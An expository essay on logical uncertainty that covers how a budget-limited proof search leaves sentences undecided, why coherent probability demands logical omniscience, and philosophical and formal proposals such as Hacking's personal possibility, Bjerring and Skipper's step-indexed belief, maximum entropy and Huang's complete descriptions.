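# Bounded theorem proving and logical uncertainty: how to treat the sentences a limited proof search leaves undecided

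## What does a limited proof search leave unknown?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic and exactly which program a computer is running can still be unsure what the program will print, because nobody has worked it out. The subject lies between mathematical logic, which studies what follows from given axioms, and probability theory, which studies degrees of belief. Its central question is how a reasoner with limited time should treat mathematical claims it has neither proved nor refuted.

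*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire to distinguish logical uncertainty from the more familiar kind. If the input came from a coin toss that nobody saw, no amount of thinking will reveal the output. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, a reasoner can work out the output given enough time.

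### Proofs, refutations and a budget

The simplest reasoner with limited time is a proof search that stops when its time runs out. It works in a formal language, whose sentences are finite strings of symbols, so a claim such as "there are infinitely many primes" has an exact written form. Some sentences serve as axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, covers nearly all of mathematics. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "A implies B". A refutation of a sentence is a proof of its negation.

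Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can go through all strings in order of length, discard those that are not proofs, and record what each proof proves. To test a sentence φ, the program searches until it finds a proof of φ or a proof of "not φ", which refutes φ. This search might never end, so the program is given a *proof budget*, which is a maximum number of steps or a maximum proof length. φ is *settled* if the search proves or refutes it within the budget, and *undecided* otherwise. If the axioms are consistent, no search can both prove and refute φ, whatever its budget.

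In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) use a machine of this design with no time limit. It accepts a sentence if ZFC proves it, rejects it if ZFC disproves it, and otherwise never halts. Their algorithm runs the machine for only a fixed time on each sentence, and this limit creates the third outcome, in which the sentence is left undecided.

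"Undecided" always refers to some prover and some budget. In *Logical Induction* the standard example is a prover that by day n has published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The published list only grows, so a sentence can leave the undecided pile once and never goes back. The authors want to keep what a reasoner already has apart from what it could get by further computing, and they illustrate the gap with a long row of ones joined by plus signs: is the sum even? Anyone can find out, but first they have to stop and count. (Philosophers have built models of knowledge around the same gap.)

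### Undecided is not independent

When a search ends without deciding φ, a proof or a refutation may exist beyond the budget, or neither may exist at any length. If neither exists, φ is *independent* of the axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that independent sentences exist for every consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, including PA and ZFC if they are consistent. Independence depends only on the axioms, so a larger budget never settles an independent sentence, though it may settle others that the search left undecided.

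No procedure can always tell the two apart. This follows from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives this as the classic example of a question that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, cannot answer in general.

No program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is independent of PA, because such a classifier would let us solve the halting problem. For any program M, let φ be the sentence "M halts". If M halts, PA proves φ, because the record of the whole run is a finite calculation that we can check in PA. So if the classifier labels φ independent, M never halts. If it labels φ not independent, an unbounded proof search will eventually find a proof or a refutation of φ, and provided PA proves nothing false about programs, we can tell from the result whether M halts.

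The same argument shows that no computable limit on proof length is enough for every sentence. Suppose a computable rule took the length of a sentence and returned a proof length within which every non-independent sentence of that size could be proved or refuted. A search that reached this limit and found nothing would show that the sentence is independent, so we could use the rule to decide which sentences are independent, which is impossible. So for any computable limit, some sentence can be proved or refuted, but only by a proof longer than the limit.

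We can often say more about a particular sentence. "The 10^100th digit of π is a 7" cannot be independent, because a program can compute the digit and halt, and the record of its run is a proof or a refutation. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) discusses a different kind of example, from Gödel: for each n, at least one digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of π is not zero. If this is false, some such stretch is all zeros, and a search that gets that far will refute the sentence. If it is true, checking individual values of n will never prove it, and a proof by another method may or may not exist.

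MacFie limits his theory to decidable problems, those for which some algorithm gives the right answer on every input, because a bet on a sentence with neither proof nor refutation has no defined outcome. This restriction excludes sentences like Gödel's, for which nobody can guarantee an answer in advance.

### Two running examples

A distant digit of π is the first of two examples that recur in this field. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit and observes that most people will give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. Nobody, as far as he knows, has the computing resources to check. This answer is strange because mathematicians have not proved that π is normal in base 10, which would mean that all blocks of digits of the same length turn up equally often in the long run, and because even a proof of normality would not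 make this particular digit random. The 1/10 still behaves like a probability. In MacFie's version, someone who knows only that the digit is odd raises the probability of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 1/5 each.

The other example concerns numbers so large that their first digit is out of reach. It uses an arrow notation, which the 2015 paper of Garrabrant and colleagues defines by three rules:

- 3↑^1 k = 3^k
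- 3↑^n 1 = 3
- 3↑^n k = 3↑^(n−1) (3↑^n (k−1))

One arrow means exponentiation, and each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. With one arrow, 3↑^1 3 = 3^3 = 27. With two, 3↑^2 3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑^3 3 is a tower of exponents 3^(3^(3^…)) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Multiplying threes together would eventually settle every sentence of the form "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1", where n is a positive integer, so none of these sentences is independent. A little arithmetic refutes the sentences for n = 1 and n = 2, since the numbers begin with 2 and 7. The sentence for n = 3 is undecided, and according to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone will ever know the answer.

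A quick guess for the probability that 3↑^3 3 begins with a 1 is 0.301. The number is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, which gives the leading digit d a frequency of log10(1 + 1/d). This is about 0.301 for d = 1 and 0.046 for d = 9. The number 3^k begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log10(3) is below log10(2), and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log10(3) is irrational. Among the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with a 1.

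There is a gap in this reasoning. The law holds for the powers of 3 taken all together, and the numbers 3↑^n 3 are an extremely thin selection from them. That the selection follows the law too is a conjecture, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the conference version of the same work, concede in a footnote. They regard it as likely and not very important, since any other fast-growing sequence that obeys the law would do as well. (The formal test that takes its name from this example asks whether a predictor's probabilities for such sentences approach 0.301.)

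The two examples differ in the evidence available. For a far digit of π, we can look at a vast number of nearer digits. For 3↑^n 3, feasible computation settles two cases, both negative. All the useful evidence comes from the wider class of powers of 3, and someone has to choose that class.

### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for this

The ordinary rules of probability do not permit these guesses. One rule is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B is true whenever A is. Suppose B is the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, because every sentence implies a true one. So, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction*, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who follows the probability rules exactly) must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to "not B", and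 B gets probability 0. In either case, the reasoner cannot give B a probability of 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to Good in 1950.

The general notion behind this is *coherence*. A function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent if

1. P(φ) = 1 for every provable φ,
2. P(φ) = 0 for every refutable φ,
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ.

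The third condition only requires probabilities to add up over exclusive cases. The first two cause trouble because the word "every" covers proofs of any length, including those that nobody has found or could write down. A coherent reasoner is therefore *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it believes.

A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's axioms hold, and PA has many models besides the familiar whole numbers. According to a theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman, a function P that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over models, so that P(φ) is the chance that φ holds in a model drawn at random. Theorems hold in every model and get 1, while sentences that PA refutes hold in none and get 0. Only independent sentences, which hold in some models and fail in others,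 can get a value strictly in between, and no search budget is large enough to settle them. A coherent function must therefore give 0 or 1 to every sentence that a larger budget would settle, even when the limited search leaves it undecided.

No program can achieve coherence, however long it runs. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, and they connect this with Gödel's theorem. Roughly, given a computable coherent P for PA, a program could go through all sentences in turn and keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing one whose conjunction with everything kept so far has probability above zero (by condition 3, at least one does). This would produce a computable, consistent list of axioms that extends PA and decides every sentence, but by Gödel's theorem, no such list exists.

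The classic defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument: a reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets on which it is bound to lose. A reasoner who gives probability 1/10 to the digit of π being a 7 will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. This guarantees a loss only against an opponent who has already computed the digit and can pick the winning side. *Logical Induction* makes the same objection, crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that the bookie need only know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. The argument therefore seems weak against giving 1/10 to a digit that nobody can compute.

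The difficulty also affects ordinary empirical reasoning. The Alignment Forum's entry *Logical Uncertainty* explains that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, which one cannot calculate without knowing what the hypothesis implies. A scientist who cannot solve a theory's equations does not know how strongly an observation supports it.

One repair is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Hacking proposed a relaxation of this kind in 1967. It removes the absurdity about 1 + 1 = 2, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the probability should be before the proof arrives. Requiring coherence in the limit of unlimited thinking time also leaves this open. They give the example of a program whose output on the input 7 is still unknown. A reasoner could be 100% sure that the output is 0, and also 100% sure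 that it is 1, until the run finishes, then correct itself and count as coherent in the limit.

### Two clocks

The reasoner still needs a requirement to meet while a sentence is undecided. To state one, it helps to consider the timing of two programs separately. The *predictor* must give each sentence a probability within its own time limit, and the prover lists sentences as it proves or refutes them. Garrabrant and colleagues ask the predictor to give high probabilities to sentences that will eventually be proved, and low probabilities to those that will be refuted, well before the proofs exist.

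The gap between the time a proof search has and the time it would need to settle a sentence can be enormous. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Introduction*, an Alignment Forum post, considers whether the probability a machine gives, at time step 2^n, to the claim that the n↑↑↑↑n-th digit of π is a 5 tends to 1/10 as n grows. For n = 3, the machine has had eight steps, and the digit is at position 3↑↑↑↑3, a number so large that even 3↑↑↑3 is tiny in comparison.

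*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives a gentler case, in which question n asks whether the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7. Suppose the predictor must answer one question a day, in order, while the prover publishes one more digit a day. The predictor must then answer question 3 on day 3, but the prover doesn't settle it until day 1,000. Question 6 is settled on day 1,000,000, when the predictor has answered a million questions and seen the correct answers to six.

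All of these questions are eventually answered. The same paper also considers a sequence that alternates such questions about π with questions about which Turing machines halt. It suggests that a good predictor should pick out the π questions and assign roughly 10% to each, moving to an extreme probability whenever it has time to compute the digit. If a machine halts, the prover will eventually prove that it does. If it runs forever, there may be no proof of that, and no general method tells the predictor which of its unanswered questions will eventually be settled.

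## Can mathematical knowledge be modelled as what is provable within a budget?

The prover's list of settled sentences suggests a simple account of mathematical knowledge. Under this account, given a proof system and a budget of n steps, a reasoner knows a sentence exactly when its search proves the sentence within n steps. It knows that a sentence is false when the search refutes it, and it doesn't know whether the undecided ones are true or false. By raising n, we can describe anyone from a beginner to the logically omniscient reasoner that coherence requires.

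This account describes a proof program well, but it is much less accurate for reasoners who remember, guess, or accept what others tell them. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to fix it while keeping the budget.

### The cost of thinking

The statistician L. J. Savage built one of the standard theories of personal probability, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets they would accept. He also saw that the theory ignores the effort of thinking. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, a reprint of his 1967 essay) opens with Savage's example. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

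Suppose a ticket on any one digit costs 10 cents and pays $1 if the digit is right. Someone who picks a ticket at random breaks even on average. Someone who computes the digit first makes 90 cents minus the cost of computing it, so computing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 90 cents. Savage's theory cannot represent this comparison, because it treats the bettor as knowing the digit from the start.

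Hacking relaxes the probability rules by first replacing logical possibility with a weaker notion, personal possibility. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, a sentence is *personally possible* for someone who does not know that it is false. A *personally entails* B if "A and not B" is not personally possible, and the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) applies only then. One way to make this precise is to set a proof budget of n steps and count a sentence as personally possible unless the search refutes it within that budget.

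Hacking himself put no such structure into the notion. He called personal entailment a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions" because he thought even modest conditions, such as closure under modus ponens, came close to giving people divine knowledge. On his theory, someone can know A, know that A implies B, and still treat "not B" as possible.

Hacking could still count some reasoning as bad. He kept the Dutch book argument but matched the reasoner with a bookmaker who knows no more than the reasoner does. Suppose someone is 80% confident that it is raining and 60% confident that it is raining or snowing. A bookmaker can sell them a $1 ticket on rain for 80 cents and buy from them a $1 ticket on "rain or snow" for 60 cents. The bookmaker gains at least 20 cents whatever the weather, because the second ticket pays whenever the first does. Any bookmaker of ordinary intelligence would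 notice this, so the reasoner is at fault.

Ellery Eells objected that this counts too many people as rational. If the reasoner hasn't noticed the conflict between the two probabilities, then a bookmaker who knows no more than the reasoner hasn't noticed it either, so the reasoner counts as rational. On this view, no mistake is so obvious that a rational person must see it. Skipper and Bjerring agree with Eells. They think Hacking was right to refuse closure conditions, but that his theory fails to describe what a person can and cannot infer with their resources.

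The statistician I. J. Good let probabilities change over time through thinking alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and he applied them to computer chess. The rules and the position already determine the result with best play, yet a player's estimate of the chances can change with every line of play they examine. A reasoner can therefore have one probability after 500 steps and another after 501, but this approach sets no standard for how well they must have reasoned at either point.

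### Limiting the sentences, or the algorithm

Another option is to limit the sentences a reasoner has to consider. Daniel Garber did this in 1983 by defining probabilities over the language of a single problem. A seventeenth-century physicist's language would have words for Newtonian mechanics but not for quantum mechanics. Garber also treated "A entails B" as a basic sentence of the language, so that the physicist could be unsure of it and learn it later.

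However, his language contains every combination of its sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not", and he required certainty about all the tautologies among them (sentences that are true whatever the truth values of their parts). Eells pointed out that some of these will be extremely complex. A truth table for a sentence with 30 basic parts has 2^30 rows, or about 1.07 billion. Skipper and Bjerring add that even a language without such sentences would misdescribe the problem, because people run out of time to reason in their language, and restricting the language does not capture that limit.

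Haim Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, offers a tighter restriction. In outline, he takes a finite set P of sentences and counts only deductions in which every line belongs to P. Relative to P, a probability must

- equal 1 for any sentence that these deductions prove,
- never fall from a sentence to another that they derive from it,
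- add up over cases that they show to be exclusive.

A deduction never needs to repeat a line, so it needs at most as many lines as P has sentences. Choosing P therefore also sets a proof budget. P doesn't have to contain the tautologies with billion-row truth tables that were a problem for Garber's version. As the reasoner thinks, it can move to a larger set and revise its probabilities.

In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi define knowledge by the output of an algorithm. Each agent has an algorithm that takes the agent's information and a sentence, and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows the sentence if the output is "yes". The algorithm is *sound* if it returns "yes" only for sentences that are true in every situation compatible with the agent's information, and "no" only for sentences that are false in at least one such situation. The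 definition doesn't mention proofs, but a proof search with a budget of n steps is one such algorithm, which returns "?" for every sentence it leaves undecided.

This definition covers any program, which is also its weakness. A sound algorithm can answer "yes" to "A and B" and "?" to A. Soundness prevents false claims to knowledge but doesn't require even the simplest inference, so Eells's complaint about Hacking also applies to this definition.

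### A chain of 1,000 steps

One could try to fix this by requiring only the easy inferences. Suppose a program runs for 1,000 ticks of its clock, and let S_k be a complete description of its memory after k ticks. The reasoner starts with S_0 and the 1,000 conditionals "S_0 implies S_1", "S_1 implies S_2" and so on, which it can read off the program. Each application of modus ponens takes it one tick further, so with a budget of 500 steps it can prove S_500 but not S_501.

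Suppose we also require that anyone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B. The reasoner knows S_500 and knows that S_500 implies S_501, so it knows S_501. By the same requirement it knows S_502, and after 500 such steps it knows S_1000. The budget no longer has any effect, since the same argument would work for a program that runs for a billion ticks.

Without the requirement, the reasoner knows S_500 and that S_500 implies S_501, but does not know S_501. The 501st inference is no harder than the fourth. With a budget of 501, the reasoner would make the 501st inference and miss the 502nd.

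Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, prove that this dilemma is general. They call a consequence trivial for a reasoner if it can be reached in at most n applications of a chosen set of inference rules. Suppose someone believes some premises Γ and every trivial consequence of their beliefs. Any conclusion q that the rules can derive from Γ has a derivation q1, q2, and so on up to q. The person believes q1 because it is a trivial consequence of Γ. This makes q2 a trivial consequence of their beliefs, so they believe q2 as well, and the argument continues until it reaches q. The proof works for any n of at least 1, so choosing a smaller n does not help.

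Rasmussen concludes that we cannot expect the knowledge of a reasoner with bounded resources to obey any closure principle except the trivial one, that if the reasoner knows a sentence, it knows that sentence.

The cutoff at 500 seems harmless as a fact about when a program stops. It becomes a problem when we call the program's output "knowledge", because we expect someone who knows something to recognise its trivial consequences. Under Bjerring and Skipper's test of *logical competence*, a person must be able to answer "yes" immediately when asked about a trivial consequence of their beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, can say right away that the streets are wet. A reasoner that has just proved S_500 fails this test for S_501 if it has no steps left.

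The philosopher Mark Jago accepts that every non-omniscient reasoner misses some trivial consequences, which he calls *epistemic oversights*. He argues that it is never determinate that a particular reasoner has a particular oversight, so nobody can rationally say "she knows this and fails to know that". This is plausible for a tired person tracing the program by hand, whose knowledge doesn't end at an exact tick, but much less plausible for our prover, because we can read in its log that it stopped at S_500. Bjerring and Skipper agree with Jago that the oversights exist but deny that indeterminacy makes them acceptable.

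### Impossible worlds and numbered steps

Their own solution starts from Jaakko Hintikka's model of belief. In the original version, a person believes p if p is true in every possible world that they cannot rule out. Each possible world obeys the laws of logic, so if p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true. Anyone who believes p therefore also believes q, which is logical omniscience again.

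In 1975, Hintikka added *impossible worlds*, which look possible to a limited reasoner but break the laws of logic. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody knows whether it follows from the axioms of PA. If it does, the conjecture is true in every possible world where the axioms are true, but it can still be false in an impossible world where they are true. Someone who can't rule out that impossible world can believe the axioms without believing the conjecture.

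If any collection of sentences counts as one of these worlds, a person can believe p without believing anything that follows from it, however obvious. If the worlds must obey some weaker logic, the person becomes omniscient in that logic. Bjerring and Skipper point out that this misdescribes a proof program for ordinary propositional logic that runs out of time, which is not reasoning perfectly in some other logic. Requiring each world to contain the trivial consequences of its contents is no better, because the argument about q1, q2 and q applies to worlds as well as to people.

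Bjerring and Skipper therefore let impossible worlds contain any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences, and describe competence separately. They write Bp for "the reasoner believes p" and ⟨n⟩Bp for "the reasoner believes p after some n steps of reasoning". ⟨n⟩Bp is true when, in every world the reasoner cannot rule out, p follows within n steps from what is true there.

In our example, the reasoner at first believes only S_0 and the conditionals. ⟨1⟩B(S_1), ⟨500⟩B(S_500) and ⟨1000⟩B(S_1000) are already true, even though the reasoner doesn't yet believe S_1. Suppose it carries out 500 steps and adds the results to its beliefs. Then ⟨1⟩B(S_501) becomes true, so if someone asks about S_501, the reasoner can answer after one more step. It passes the competence test without believing S_501 in advance. Each link in the chain adds one to the number in the brackets, so the chain doesn't make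 the reasoner omniscient.

The same point holds for entailment. Suppose the only rule lets us infer either half of an "and" sentence. Then "A and B" follows in one step from "(A and B) and (A and B)", and A follows in one step from "A and B", but deriving A from the long sentence takes two steps.

The main theorem in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* gives the general rule for combining steps. Suppose a reasoner can come to believe premises p1, …, pk after m1, …, mk steps, and q follows from them in n steps. Then the reasoner can come to believe q after m1 + … + mk + n steps. For example, if it can reach p in one step and "p implies q" in two, and inferring q from them takes one more, it can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

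Numbering the steps also explains a case that looks odd on the simple budget account. Suppose the shortest proof of A takes 300 steps, and so does the shortest proof of "A implies B". With a budget of 500 steps for each sentence, the reasoner proves both. Proving B from them takes 300 + 300 + 1 = 601 steps, so if there is no shorter route, B remains undecided. The reasoner then knows both premises but not B, which follows from them, because a proof of B by this route has to include the proofs of both premises.

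The sum in the theorem is an upper limit, because derivations can overlap. For "S_499 and S_500" the sum is 499 + 500 + 1 = 1,000 steps, but 501 are enough, since the derivation of S_500 already includes S_499.

People can also fail to combine premises they already have. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) treat a sentence's topic as part of its content. They also appeal to fragmentation, the idea that a person's knowledge comes in separate pieces. If A is in one piece and "A implies B" is in another, the person may miss B even though it is one step away, so counting steps doesn't capture this failure. But topics do little to explain our chain, because every sentence in it is about the same program's memory.

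The drawback of Bjerring and Skipper's solution is that it gives two answers to the question "what does the reasoner know?" One is what the reasoner believes at present, which may obey no logic and may include both a sentence and its negation. The other is what it could reach in n steps, which depends on an n that someone has to choose. The cutoff between S_500 and S_501 remains, but it now marks how far the reasoner can get from its current beliefs, and it moves forward as the reasoner works.

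### The choice of rules and the order of search

The number of steps a proof takes depends on which inferences count as single steps. Bjerring and Skipper give the example of a reasoner that believes "p implies q" and "not q". If its only rule is modus tollens, it can infer "not p" from these two sentences but nothing else, however large its budget. With a complete set of rules for propositional logic, it can infer far more.

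The choice of rules also matters when both systems prove the same theorems. Give our reasoner an extra rule that applies modus ponens twice in a row, so that it moves two ticks ahead in one step. A budget of 500 now takes it to S_1000. Its axioms are the same, and the rule proves nothing that it couldn't prove before. The budget account nevertheless says that it has gone from knowing half the run to knowing all of it. (Between richer proof systems, the difference in length can be enormously greater than a factor of two.)

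Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave both R and n open. An inference that is trivial for an experienced logician may not be trivial for a first-year philosophy student, and they want a framework that can describe both people. As a result, the framework yields no predictions about either person until someone specifies the rules and the number of steps.

A different problem is that a short proof may still be hard to find. Suppose a reasoner can choose among three inferences at each stage, and only one sequence of ten choices leads to q. The derivation has ten steps, so ⟨10⟩Bq is true, but it describes a reasoner that makes the right choice every time. A reasoner that tries the sequences one after another may have to go through 3^10 = 59,049 of them.

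Bjerring and Skipper also define an operator [n]B, for what the reasoner believes after *any* n steps. They acknowledge that this is equivalent to what the reasoner already believes, because it could spend all its steps repeating earlier inferences. This operator therefore describes a reasoner that may make no progress, whereas the other describes one that always chooses well. A real search lies somewhere between them, but the operators don't specify where.

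Algorithmic knowledge does better on this point, because an algorithm has a definite search order. Suppose a reasoner with 500 steps has two programs to trace, each with 1,000 ticks. If it uses all its steps on the first program, it knows 500 ticks of that program and none of the other. If it alternates, it knows 250 ticks of each. Halpern, Moses and Vardi's definition gives the right answer in both cases. Under this definition, two reasoners with the same axioms, rules and budget can know different things, so "provable within 500 steps" does not fully describe what either knows.

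### Confidence without a proof

The budget account also treats all undecided sentences alike. Goldbach's conjecture is unproved, but computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, and mathematicians widely believe it. Yet it has the same status on the account as "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", which nobody has reason to believe.

A defender can reply that knowledge in mathematics requires proof, so that Goldbach's conjecture is only a well-supported belief. That standard is reasonable for a journal, but it excludes most of what people learn from others. Many people know that Fermat's last theorem is true because they have read that Andrew Wiles proved it, though very few of them could reproduce the proof. The defender must either deny that these people know the theorem or add it to their premises. Bjerring and Skipper's model allows the second option, because a reasoner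 can believe a sentence outright without having derived it, but the model cannot represent how well the evidence supports that belief.

Degrees of belief can at least record the difference between Goldbach's conjecture and the digit of π. They can also let confidence fall gradually along the chain. Suppose the reasoner is certain of S_0 and of all the conditionals, but gives S_1000 a probability of only 1/10. This is impossible if confidence may never fall across a trivial step, because S_1000 would then have to be as certain as S_0. If small falls are allowed, the reasoner can spread the total fall of 0.9 evenly over the 1,000 links, losing 0.0009 at each.

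No single link then seems a serious mistake. A bookmaker who sells the reasoner a $1 ticket on S_k and buys one on S_(k+1) makes less than a tenth of a cent. But a bookmaker who has traced the whole program can sell a ticket on S_0 for $1, buy one on S_1000 for 10 cents, and be certain of making 90 cents. Graded belief replaces the sharp break after S_500 with a small inconsistency at every step.

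Skipper and Bjerring extend their numbered steps to degrees of belief. They give each world that the reasoner can't rule out a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of A is the total weight of the worlds where A is true. The probability the reasoner can reach after n steps is the total weight of the worlds from which A follows within n steps. Someone who has not computed a particular digit of π might have ten worlds, each with weight 1/10 and a different value for the digit. If the computation takes a million steps, a budget of 500 steps rightly leaves every value at 1/10.

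Suppose the reasoner then completes the computation and finds that the digit is a 7. If all ten worlds contain the arithmetic that the computation uses, "the digit is a 7" now follows in each of them, so its probability is 1. But reasoning only adds sentences to a world and doesn't change its weight. The world that contained "the digit is a 3" still contains it, so that answer keeps its probability of 1/10, as do the other eight wrong answers. The ten probabilities add up to 1.9. The reasoner needs a further rule for discarding worlds that turn out to contain a contradiction, and a way to choose the initial weights.

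In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) argue that personal probability can express what someone thinks about a mathematical claim, without a new kind of probability. A person who gives probability 1/10 to each possible value of a digit that can be computed is incoherent by the usual standard, but incoherence comes in degrees. In earlier work, they measured it by comparing the loss a bookmaker can force on the person with the size of the bets. If the bookmaker has computed the digit and they bet on a ticket that pays $1 if it is 7, the person's sure loss is 90 cents if the digit is 7 and 10 cents if it is not.

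This approach keeps ordinary probability theory as the standard and treats mathematical ignorance as a measurable departure from it. It needs no proof budget, so it avoids both the cutoff and the choice of rules. But it is less helpful to the person placing the bet, who can't find out which of the two losses they face without knowing the digit, and so without doing the computation that Savage thought might cost more than the prize.

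## What probability should an undecided sentence get?

In Skipper and Bjerring's model, the ten worlds with different values for the digit of π each started with a weight of 1/10, but the model doesn't determine that weight. It seems right because a digit has ten possible values and we have no reason to prefer any of them, but most undecided sentences don't have such an obvious list of cases.

MacFie interprets the probability of an undecided sentence as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. People can name a price without knowing whether the sentence is true, whether it is about arithmetic or the weather, but this interpretation doesn't determine which price they should name.

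### One half for everything

The cheapest rule gives every undecided sentence a probability of 1/2. It needs no input beyond the sentence and takes no time.

MacFie points out that this rule is the best available in the worst case, where an opponent picks the question. A predictor's score is the square of the gap between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Answering 1/2 always scores 1/4. A predictor that scores below 1/4 on every question must give more than 1/2 to every true sentence and less than 1/2 to every false one, so rounding its probabilities would answer every question correctly. If the budget is too small to answer every question correctly, no predictor within that budget can beat 1/2 in the worst case.

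But most questions aren't chosen by an opponent. Someone who gives probability 1/2 to each of the ten sentences "the 10^100th digit of π is a 0", "the 10^100th digit of π is a 1" and so on will pay $5 for ten tickets that each pay $1 if their sentence is true, even though exactly one of them will pay. The bookmaker who sells the tickets doesn't need to know anything about π, so even Hacking would count this as a mistake.

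A slightly cleverer rule, which estimates a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven lower and upper bounds, has the same defect. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give it as a bad example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If nobody has proved anything about A and B, the rule gives 1/2 to each of "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither", although exactly one of these is true. To avoid this, a rule has to account for how the sentences are related.

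### Maximum entropy and the list of sentences

The principle of maximum entropy can assign probabilities to undecided sentences. We list the sentences of interest, write down every combination of truth values, and delete the combinations that the proved relations rule out. We then choose the probabilities p of the remaining combinations to maximize the entropy, −Σ p log p. If the relations only delete combinations, each remaining combination gets equal probability. The ten possible values of an unknown digit get 1/10 each, and the four combinations for two unrelated sentences A and B get 1/4 each.

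Suppose we prove "A implies B". This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, leaving three equally likely cases, so P(A) = 1/3 and P(B) = 2/3. This looks reasonable, since A is the stronger claim.

Now add a sentence C to the list, together with a proof of "C implies A". Four cases remain:

- none of the three is true
- only B is true
- A and B are true and C is false
- all three are true

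A is true in two of the four, so P(A) has risen to 1/2. The only change is that someone wrote down a stronger claim, which gives us no evidence for or against A.

Adding related claims to the list can push A's probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like. With ten claims that each imply A and are otherwise unrelated, A is true in 1,024 cases and false in two, so its probability is 99.8%. If we instead add ten consequences of A, A is true in one case and false in 2,048, so its probability is about 0.05%.

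If we know that C is the sentence "A and D", we can complete the list by adding D and the full definition of C. That leaves six cases, with A true in two of them, so P(A) returns to 1/3. This repair requires us to know how C is built out of A, but often we know only that one conjecture implies another.

Another repair is to assign the probabilities one at a time and never revise an earlier one. The results then depend on the order. If we split the weight evenly wherever the relations allow, the order B, A, C gives B 1/2, A 1/4 and C 1/8, while the order C, A, B gives C 1/2, A 3/4 and B 7/8.

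Maximum entropy can also be slower than looking for a proof. A list of 300 sentences has 2^300 combinations of truth values, or about 2 × 10^90. Checking whether any combination fits all the relations is the satisfiability problem, and nobody has a method for it that is fast in general. Maximum entropy doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class either, because whoever draws up the list has already made an equivalent choice.

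### Huang's complete descriptions

One way to remove that choice is to list every case that the language can express. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, does this with a construction of Hintikka's. If a language has finitely many predicates, then for each limit on how deeply the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x" can be nested, there is a finite list of mutually exclusive, complete descriptions of a world. Every sentence of that depth is equivalent to an "or" of some of these descriptions. The reasoner gives each description a weight, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of its descriptions.

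Suppose the only predicate is "x < y", with no axioms about it yet. At depth 1, an individual is either smaller than itself or not. A description specifies which of these two kinds of individual exist, so there are four descriptions. With equal weights, "something is smaller than itself" gets probability 1/2.

At greater depths, some descriptions contradict themselves. Some contradictions are obvious, as when a description says that some individual has a smaller one but that no individual is smaller than anything. Others take long proofs to expose. A search with no time limit would eventually find every contradiction, but no program can always tell whether a description that is still unrefuted contains one. We can therefore run a refuter with a proof budget, give zero weight to the descriptions it refutes, and rescale the rest. Huang calls a reasoner "reasonable" if, roughly, it gives zero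 only to possibilities it has refuted.

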